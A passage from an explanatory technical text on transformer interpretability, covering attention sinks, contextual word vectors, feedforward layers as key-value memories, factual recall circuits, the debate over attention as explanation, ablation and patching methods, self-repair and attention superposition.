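The weights on real tokens can then sum to less than one. Fu and colleagues saw no first-token sink in the models of this type that they examined. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) added the same mechanism to a 10-billion-parameter model. The learned sink took most of the sink attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity didn't improve consistently, so they left the mechanism out of their final design.

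One possible reason is that $b$ is the same for every query, whereas the first token's score depends on the query. A head can therefore use the first token to switch off for particular queries, even when other tokens match well. Attending to the first token can also add a constant vector to the residual stream, which a sink without a value vector can't do.

### Reading attention maps

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that sinks make models harder to interpret. Most obviously, the first token can look like the most important one in the text even when its value contributes almost nothing.

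Leaving the sink out of an attention map and rescaling the other weights hides how much weight the sink received. In the example with values 9, 3 and 0, the rescaled weights are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107 with or without the sink, so the two maps look identical even though one head outputs 7.40 and the other 0.44. A map without sinks should therefore also show the sink's weight. Multiplying each weight by the size of the value it applies to is better still, because it also distinguishes sinks that do nothing from sinks that broadcast.

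A head that attends mostly to a sink on one set of texts may be important on others. Ran-Milo points to a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many tokens in code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Someone who looked only at the articles would conclude that the head does nothing.

Heads with strong sinks tend to be less important. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ablated heads one at a time in three models and found that removing those with the strongest BOS sinks barely affected accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Removing many of them at once did more harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, at a pruning ratio of 25%, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

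## How do attention and feedforward layers change what a word's vector represents?

When a head attends to ordinary tokens rather than a sink, its output changes the vector at the current position. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every text, but what the heads and MLPs add to it makes it different in "river bank" and "savings bank".

An early attention head can bring information about "river" to "bank", and the MLP can then respond to the combination. Let $r$ be 1 if the residual stream contains "river" and 0 if not, and define $b$ the same way for "bank". A hidden unit that computes $\max(0, r + b - 1)$ is active only when both are present, so the MLP can use it to add "land beside water" only in that case.

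In "The bank of the river was muddy", the causal mask prevents "river" from changing the vector at "bank". The model can still compute the right sense of "bank", but only from "river" onward, where heads can attend to both words.

### Measuring the effect of context

The usual measure compares a word's vectors in two sentences by the angle between them. Cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and cosine distance is one minus the similarity:

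$$\cos(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\|u\|\,\|w\|}$$

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) applied it to pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where the cue comes before the noun. People had rated how related the two uses of the noun were on a scale from 1 to 5. In Pythia models, the distances explained 15% of the variation in these ratings at 14 million parameters, 52% at 410 million and 60% at 6.9 billion. Agreement among the raters corresponded to 64%.

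In the smallest model, one head directed an average of 76% of the noun's attention to the cue. But the cue was always the word just before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would do the same. Rivière and Trott therefore tried other wordings, such as "gaseous kind of atmosphere". The heads in the smallest model performed poorly on these wordings, while several in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the cue. Ablating the selected heads made the models worse at separating the senses, especially the smallest model.

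Raw cosine similarity can mislead because a model's vectors often share a large common component. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, but without the shared 10 their similarity is 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that the average similarity between random words in GPT-2 is about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last layer.

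This may help to explain a result in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026). In three models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters, the vectors for two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer near the end, but the next-token predictions differed most in the final layer. Small differences in angle can therefore have large effects on the output.

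Some of their test sentences don't suit causal models, though. One pair is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The text up to "bank" is the same in both, so the vectors at "bank" are identical and swapping them would change nothing. In other pairs the earlier words differ, but often for reasons unrelated to the sense of the ambiguous word.

Older work mostly studied masked models such as BERT, which learn to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) describes a finding that these models represent a token's identity in the lower layers, something more general in the middle layers, and the identity again in the top layers. This suits their training task, which is to predict the token at the same position, whereas a causal model has to predict the next token.

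Cosine distance shows that a vector changed, but not which words changed it. Context-mixing scores estimate how much each position contributes to another position's vector. One way to compute them is to set a token's value vectors to zero and measure how the vectors at other positions change. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) reports that Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) used this method, and points out that it has the same effect as blocking attention to that token.

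Researchers can also interpret an intermediate vector with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to it as if the remaining layers did nothing. When Geva, Bastings and colleagues applied it to the last token of "Iron Man" at layer 40 of a 48-layer GPT-2 model, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The readout is approximate, particularly in early layers, which may represent information in different directions from the last layer.

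### The feedforward layer as a key-value memory

The prompt need not mention Marvel for the model to add it to the vector at "Man", so the information must come from the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that much of it comes from the MLPs. Without biases, an MLP's output is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{m} \max(0,\, x \cdot k_m)\, v_m$$

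where the key $k_m$ is a column of $W_1$ and the value $v_m$ is the matching row of $W_2$. Each key tests for a pattern in $x$, and the strength of the match determines how much of the value the layer adds.

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, had already shown how close this is to attention. Replacing the maximum with a softmax gives

$$\sum_m \frac{\exp(x \cdot k_m)}{\sum_n \exp(x \cdot k_n)}\, v_m$$

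which is an attention head with $x$ as the query and a fixed list of keys and values. They then built models with no MLPs at all. Each head attended to the tokens in the text and to a list of learned key-value pairs, and the models predicted text about as well as standard transformers. Vaswani and colleagues had noticed the similarity too, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out.

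The main difference is where the entries come from:

| | Attention head | Feedforward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | computed from the prompt | learned in training, the same for every prompt |
| Number of entries | one per visible token | fixed (2,048 in the original transformer) |
| Weights | compete, and sum to one | independent, and can all be zero |

A head can therefore use a name that appears for the first time in the prompt, while an MLP can only add what training has put into its weights. *The Dual Form* makes this connection explicit for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training step adds the product of an input $x_t$ and an error signal $e_t$ to the weights. If the layer started with weights $W_0$, its output is

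$$xW = xW_0 + \sum_t (x \cdot x_t)\, e_t$$

This has the form of attention without a softmax, with the layer's training inputs as keys.

The difference in weights also lets an MLP add nothing without needing a sink. Suppose three entries have values 9, 3 and 0, and all three keys match poorly, scoring −1. The MLP outputs 0, but a softmax gives each entry a third of the weight and outputs 4.

To find out what the entries store, Geva, Schuster and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model. They found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes". Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as text about television shows. This test was easy to pass, since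 a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 examples and one person judged each key. The strongest examples also may not represent what a key does when it is activated more weakly.

The evidence on values is more mixed. If a value stores what tends to follow its key's pattern, its top token should match the next word in the text that activates the key most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate rose to only about 3.5% in the upper layers. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so the link is real, but most entries don't simply look up the next word.

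An MLP usually blends many entries rather than retrieving one at a time. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 entries were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual entry. "Memory" is still a good description of where the information comes from, and the individual entries are still useful to study. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's vectors into interpretable parts.

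### Recalling that the capital of France is Paris

A model that completes "The capital of France is" has to combine a subject, "France", with a relation, "capital of". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised picture of the first part of such a process, in which an MLP at "Jordan" combines features already in the stream and then adds associated facts, such as "plays basketball". Geva, Bastings and colleagues proposed an account of the whole process:

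1. Early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position in the prompt.
3. Later heads attend from the last position to the subject and extract the fact that fits the relation.

They tested this on about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using only prompts that the models answered correctly. In the table, "related words" is the share of the top 50 tokens in the logit-lens readout that also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The last three rows are for GPT-2.

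| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Block attention from the last position to the subject, in middle and upper layers | probability of the answer falls by up to 60% |
| Block attention from the last position to the other words, in somewhat earlier layers | probability of the answer falls by 35–45% |
| Zero the outputs of ten early MLPs at the subject | related words fall by about 88% |
| Zero the attention outputs there instead | related words fall by less than 30% |
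| Give later heads an early version of the subject's vector | extraction of the answer falls by up to 50% |

In GPT-2, the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position was the final answer in 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for MLPs. When the heads extracted an answer, it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens read out from the vector at the subject's position, so the heads were not just copying the most prominent fact about the subject.

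*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used activation patching along particular paths to find a similar process for capital cities in GPT-2 Medium. MLPs built up the vector at "France", and later heads attended to it from "is" and raised the logit of "Paris". Patching the heads' values at the country had a larger effect than patching their queries or keys.

But the heads might also move "France" to the last position, to be converted to "Paris" later. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found evidence of this in GPT-2 small. At the last position, the country became prominent in the readout at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They attributed the change mainly to an MLP. One head could also do part of the conversion, since its OV circuit mapped some countries'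 raw embeddings to their capitals.

All these routes include a head that attends from "is" to "France", so the attention pattern can't distinguish them. They also show that models store facts outside MLPs. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found a head whose OV matrix linked the subject to the answer, which fits Wong's finding that small attention layers can store facts.

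The process is different when the prompt contains the answer. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) found that when the correct capital was added to the prompt, attention contributed most to producing the answer, and the readout no longer switched from country to capital. Ferrando and colleagues likewise describe evidence that MLPs at the subject contribute more to memorised answers than to answers taken from the prompt.

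### What newer studies have changed

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this as the standard account, but notes that several mechanisms can add up to produce one answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two such mechanisms for facts that depend on a date. In one, the date changes the vector at the subject, and heads then read the answer from that vector. In the other, the last position attends directly to the date, and MLPs at that position promote the answer that fits it. Most prompts used both mechanisms, so a model can combine extracting a finished fact with working it out at the last position.

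The balance between attention and MLPs may also vary across model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) added noise to the subject, then restored individual outputs to see which recovered the answer. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. But when they kept those attention layers in their noisy state, recovery hardly changed. They concluded that this second test was too weak, and a third test, which zeroed attention outputs, supported the first result.

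Even so, this doesn't show that the attention layers store the facts. The last token of a subject such as "Angela Merkel" needs information from the earlier tokens before the model can identify the person, so cutting off attention there would damage recall even if the MLPs stored every fact.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, challenged the idea that a fact has one location at all. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vectors at the name through only some of the layers. At the others they substituted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. They searched for the smallest sets of layers that worked, using 2,000 prompts per model:

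| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer needed at the name | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average steps needed, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Searches that skipped at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different set of layers that also worked | 80.1% | 82.7% |

These results support the claim that early processing at the subject matters, but they make it hard to assign a fact to a particular layer. They may also explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where other tests locate it, since an edit can work by changing any necessary step. Hochman and colleagues caution that models may not use the alternative routes in normal runs. Their method also treats each layer as a unit, so it can't show how much the layer's MLP contributes.

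### Grindrod's theory of context and meaning

Philosophers disagree about how much the meaning of a sentence depends on context. For example, if brown leaves are painted green, "The leaves are green" may be true in one conversation and false in another. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) argues that the transformer architecture implies a new position in this debate. Grindrod assumes that language models interpret what they read, and that a word's final vector is its interpretation in context. The token embedding is then the word's standing meaning, which stays the same in every text.

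He compares this picture with three existing views:

- Indexicalism allows context to affect what a sentence says only where the words call for it, as "I" and "here" do. Attention changes every word's vector, whether or not anything in its embedding calls for it, so Grindrod concludes that transformers don't fit this view.
- Radical contextualism holds that standing meanings are the wrong kind of thing to be part of what a sentence says, and always need context to complete them. Grindrod replies that embeddings and final vectors are the same kind of object, and that embeddings already carry a lot of meaning. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "bike".
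- Semantic minimalism holds that words, and the sentences built from them, have a literal meaning that doesn't vary with context. Transformers have a fixed embedding for each word, but no obvious counterpart for a sentence. The vectors for "Birds fly" change if another sentence comes first.

The result is a middle position, in which words have real standing meanings but context practically always changes them.

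Grindrod finds a similar mixture in the debate about polysemy, where one word has several related senses, such as "book" meaning an object or its contents. One account lists the senses separately. Another starts from a core meaning that context modifies. A third treats the possible meanings as a continuous region of a space. Transformers combine the last two, since a single embedding acts as the core and context can move it to any of indefinitely many points.

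Grindrod acknowledges that transformers treat a word's unrelated meanings the same way as related senses. The neighbours of "rock" in BERT include both "boulder" and "punk", so one core has to cover both stones and music. People seem to process words with unrelated meanings differently from words with related senses, which counts against the theory as an account of human language, though Grindrod notes that an embedding might also encode that a word is ambiguous.

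A more serious objection is that the final vector may not be an interpretation of the word. In a causal model, the vector at "is" in "The capital of France is" comes to represent a prediction of "Paris", which is not part of what "is" means. The vector at "France" comes to encode facts about the country that few philosophers would count as part of the word's meaning. Grindrod sets the feedforward layers aside because he thinks context enters through attention, but those layers supply many of these facts.

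The objection also weakens Grindrod's reply to radical contextualism. Embeddings and final vectors have the same number of dimensions because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, whatever the vectors represent. The neighbours of "horse" are better evidence, but they show only that an embedding contains information about meaning, which a radical contextualist can accept. Grindrod also offers a weaker version of his project, in which a transformer is only a model of how a system could interpret language. This version doesn't require language models to understand anything, but he still needs a reason to identify a word's meaning in context with its final vector rather than one from a middle layer.

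## How can researchers tell what a head does?

A head that attends from "is" to "France" might be extracting "Paris" or only moving "France", and its attention weights look the same either way. Even so, researchers have often presented attention maps, which shade each word by its weight, as explanations of a model's output. Three papers in 2019 debated whether the weights can explain the output.

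### The dispute over attention maps

The papers studied models with a simpler design than the transformer, mainly text classifiers. A recurrent encoder reads the text and produces one vector per word, a single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer classifies the result.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each word would affect the output. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class.

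Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. For one negative film review, the model put a lot of weight on "waste" and gave an output of 0.01, meaning clearly negative. Weights that favoured "was" gave the same output. They found such alternatives for many texts, but not for the records of patients with diabetes, where a few words gave strong evidence and changing the weights did change the prediction.

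The encoder is probably part of the reason, because it can spread information about the whole text to every word's vector. If three vectors all have a sentiment value of −3, any attention weights give an average of −3. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They removed vectors from the average, rescaled the remaining weights and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the vector with the most weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But for one type of model, in 84–90% of test documents, neither removal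 changed the class.

Serrano and Smith also removed vectors in order of importance until the model's predicted class changed. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention weight at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, ranking by weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They ran four tests of their own:

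- **Uniform weights.** Replacing attention with a plain average lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01 on three of six datasets. Changing the weights on such datasets reveals little, because the model hardly needs attention there. On the diabetes data, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random starts.** Retraining the same model sometimes changed the weights considerably, so a large difference between two sets of weights is not always unusual.
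- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked on all four datasets they tried, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found.
- **Weights as guides.** They gave fixed weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights were useful outside the original model.

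The table shows the F1 scores from the last test:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

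The original weights contain information about which words matter, since they help a network that has no access to context. But an adversarially trained model can make the same predictions with different weights. The two sides disagree mostly about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention can give a plausible account of a prediction, while Jain and Wallace want a faithful account of what caused it.

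Later work has not produced one answer for every model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes an argument that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tests whether attention-based explanations help people understand a model and reaches the negative conclusion in its title. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes the more moderate view that attention maps help researchers form hypotheses, which they must then test by ablation or similar methods.

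The 2019 experiments don't transfer directly to transformers, which have many heads in many layers, but the problem with the encoder still applies. After the first layer, a transformer's heads attend to vectors that already contain information from other positions, so weight on a position is not the same as weight on the word there.

### Weighting by the value

Attention maps also leave out the size of what a head copies. The vector that position $j$ adds at position $i$ is $\alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$, and its length is

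$$\alpha_{ij}\, \|x_j W_{OV}\|$$

Suppose a separator token gets a weight of 0.8 and a word gets a weight of 0.1, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 3. The word then adds a vector of length 0.3, nearly four times as long as the separator's 0.08, even though the separator would look eight times as important in an attention map.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these lengths in BERT. Separator tokens received very large weights but contributed little, because heads that gave them more weight tended to have shorter vectors for them (a rank correlation of −0.69). Sinks that do nothing show the same pattern. BERT also discounted common words by giving them shorter vectors. Vector length correlated with word rarity at 0.75, while attention weight had almost no correlation with it.

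Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to its German counterpart. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the weights and 25.0% using the lengths, compared with 28.4% for a standard word-alignment program.

However, a vector's length doesn't reflect its direction. If two positions add vectors of the same length in opposite directions, both look important, but the vectors cancel out. A long vector may also point in a direction that no later part of the model uses. Researchers have to change a head's output to find out whether it matters.

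### Changing a head's output

Ablation replaces a head's output with something less informative, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose a head outputs 11 when the subject is plural and 9 when it is singular. A later layer subtracts 10 and favours "are" if the result is positive. For "The keys to the cabinet", the options are:

| Replacement | Head's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
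| None | 11 | +1, favours "are" |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −10, strongly favours "is" |
| Mean ablation, over singular and plural prompts | 10 | 0, no preference |
| Resample ablation, from a prompt starting "The key" | 9 | −1, favours "is" |

Zero ablation has by far the largest effect, mostly because the later layer relies on the head's average output of 10. Mean ablation removes only what varies between the reference prompts, here whether the subject is singular or plural. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output from another prompt, so it can add misleading information as well as remove information. The effect of mean ablation also depends on the choice of reference prompts. If they all had plural subjects, the mean would be 11 and mean ablation would do nothing.

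*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives a clear example from a tiny transformer that a program compiled to compute the proportion of x's so far in a text. One head needs position information from the input. This information is the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves it intact and the head's connection to it seems unnecessary, while zero ablation removes it and breaks the model. Three automated search methods seemed to fail on this model because they used resample ablation but were scored against an answer based on zero ablation. All three scored perfectly against an answer based on resample ablation.

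Researchers can also ablate only a head's choice of where to attend. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces the attention pattern with equal weights on all visible tokens and leaves the values unchanged. The head then computes a plain average, so the damage measures how much the model depends on that head to select tokens by content.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. In one form, resample ablation, the value comes from a different prompt and disrupts the answer. Researchers can also do the reverse, running the model on a corrupted prompt and restoring one head's output from the normal run. Ablation tests whether a head is necessary for the answer, while restoration tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one fixes the corrupted run, but ablating one in the normal run doesn't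 change the answer. If the model needs both heads, ablating either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't fix it.

These interventions measure a head's total effect, including its influence on later layers. Its direct contribution to the output can be calculated without any intervention. Because the final residual stream is a sum, each head adds its own amount to a token's logit:

$$\text{direct contribution} = \frac{\text{head}_i W^O_h \cdot u_t}{S}$$

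Here $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, and $S$ is the factor by which the final LayerNorm divides the residual stream. The formula leaves out LayerNorm's other steps. A previous-token head might contribute almost nothing directly to the logits but still be essential to an induction head.

Path patching finds out which later component uses a head's output. To test whether head $h$ affects the query of a later head $r$, researchers take the following steps:

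1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with $h$'s output from the changed prompt and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. Save the query that $r$ would have computed.
3. Run the original prompt normally, except that $r$ uses the saved query.

The change in the answer is the effect of $h$ through $r$'s query alone. The second step recomputes the MLPs, so the path from $h$ to $r$ can include them, but it can't pass through another head.

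### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The explanation was a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and it included 26 of the model's 144 heads. It was the most detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model at the time.

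They worked backwards from the output, but the information flows in this order:

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal about its position. Two previous-token heads have marked "went" as coming after "John", so four induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went" and add to the same signal.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S is for the subject, John) attend mainly to the second "John" and copy the signal to the last position.
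3. The signal changes the queries of three name-mover heads, so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", which gets an average weight of 0.59.
4. The name movers copy "Mary" and raise its logit. Two negative name movers do the opposite and lower it.

The other eight heads in the circuit are backup name movers, which mostly take over when the name movers are missing. Unusually, the induction heads' output is used here to locate the first "John" rather than to predict "went".

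Wang and colleagues tested the signal from the S-inhibition heads by patching in their outputs from altered prompts. The signal had two parts, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Let $p$ be 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Let $t$ be 1 if the name is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is the other name in the sentence. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" was then approximately

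$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Position therefore matters more than the name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John".

Across many such sentences, the full model's average logit difference was 3.56, so the right name was typically about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the heads outside the circuit, the difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original. They took the means from sentences with the same grammar but three different names. They left all the MLPs in place, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not a complete explanation.

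Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of such a sentence, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead had no such effect. They acknowledge that people could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

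### How complete is the circuit?

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still leave out a large part of the mechanism. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, either can reproduce the behaviour on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers removed random heads or all the heads of one type. But when the researchers searched for the set of heads whose removal produced the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was incomplete by their own standard.

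Miller and colleagues later showed that the 87% score depends on details of the test. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the median score rose to well over 100%. Resample ablation tended to give lower scores than mean ablation. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

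The score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Dividing first gives scores of 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used an automated method to find how many connections a circuit needs for the same task. In a standard model, 1,000 connections reached 85% of the full behaviour, but reaching 95% took 16,000. In a model with adversarial training, 95% took only 2,000. A small circuit can therefore explain most of a behaviour while the rest is spread over many more connections, but how many depends on the model.

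### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to disappear. The backup name movers contributed more, and the negative name movers lowered the right answer's logit less. This is self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several families of models. They compared the actual change in the correct token's logit with the change in the ablated head's direct contribution:

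$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and resample ablation reduces this contribution to about zero, the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed this self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token became more likely after the ablation.

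Some self-repair doesn't involve any later head or MLP. The final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that depends on its size, and removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. If the factor falls to $S'$, all the remaining contributions grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they consider the estimate rough.

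Another cause is that later components often partly cancel what earlier ones write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. McDougall and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads have the same effect in this task.

Neither mechanism requires the model to have learned to repair itself. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected of producing backup heads, therefore can't be the only cause. Rushing and Nanda also saw backup name movers copying names in ordinary text without any ablation. They suggest that the earlier name movers usually copy the name first and signal that it has been copied, in which case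 "backup" is misleading.

Ablating one head often understates what it does in a normal run, because later components partly compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda think this is a limited problem for finding circuits, since the most important heads usually still stand out, but researchers could leave out borderline ones. Ablating heads that likely substitute for one another at the same time can reveal a role they share. Freezing LayerNorm or using path patching also prevents some of the compensation. Ablation can also overstate a head's role, because replacing its output with a value the model never normally encounters may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to what the head does.

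### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | where a head attends on particular texts | what it copies, and whether the model uses it |
| Weight times vector length | how much each position adds to the head's output | whether the additions cancel, and whether later layers use them |
| Direct contribution | how much the head itself raises or lowers a token's logit | its effects through later layers |
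| Mean or resample ablation | whether the answer depends on information that differs between the chosen prompts | the head's full role, if other parts compensate |
| Zero ablation | whether the model needs the head's output at all, including its constant part | which information it needs |
| Restoring an output in a corrupted run | whether that output is enough to recover the answer | whether the model needs it in a normal run |
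| Path patching | which later component uses the head's output | how the rest of the model would respond |

If ablating a head has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the head does nothing. The name movers looked almost dispensable when Wang and colleagues ablated them, but they had the largest positive direct effects on the answer, and their OV circuits copied names more than 95% of the time. All of these results also apply only to the prompts the researchers used.

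## Is a single head the right unit of explanation?

The indirect-object circuit is a list of heads with a role for each. Explanations like this work best when heads and jobs match one to one. But successor heads also complete acronyms and copy tokens, and three name movers all copy "Mary".

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that such mismatches are common. An attention layer would then carry out more separate operations than it has heads, with operations spread across multiple heads that each contribute to several operations. The name comes from superposition in vectors, where a model represents more features than a vector has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

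Two heads are enough to show how an operation can span heads. Suppose both read the same feature and write it in the same direction, but head 1's OV circuit multiplies it by 1.75 and head 2's multiplies it by −0.75:

| | Weight on token A | Weight on token B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Head 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.75 × head 1 − 0.75 × head 2 | 1 | 0 |

Together, the two heads copy the feature from A alone, although neither attends only to A. If the multipliers are swapped, the same heads can copy a different feature from B alone. Neither head's attention map would show these operations, and ablating either head would disrupt both operations.

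### Evidence that operations span heads

Superposition does arise in small trained models. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained one attention layer to solve several regression tasks from examples in its input. The heads specialised by task when there were more heads than tasks, but single heads handled several tasks at once when there were more tasks than heads, though fewer than twice as many.

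In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for computations spread across several heads in an 18-layer language model. They trained a network to imitate one attention layer using 100,000 features. Each feature detects something at one position and moves that information to others, using its own fixed combination of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the imitation needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

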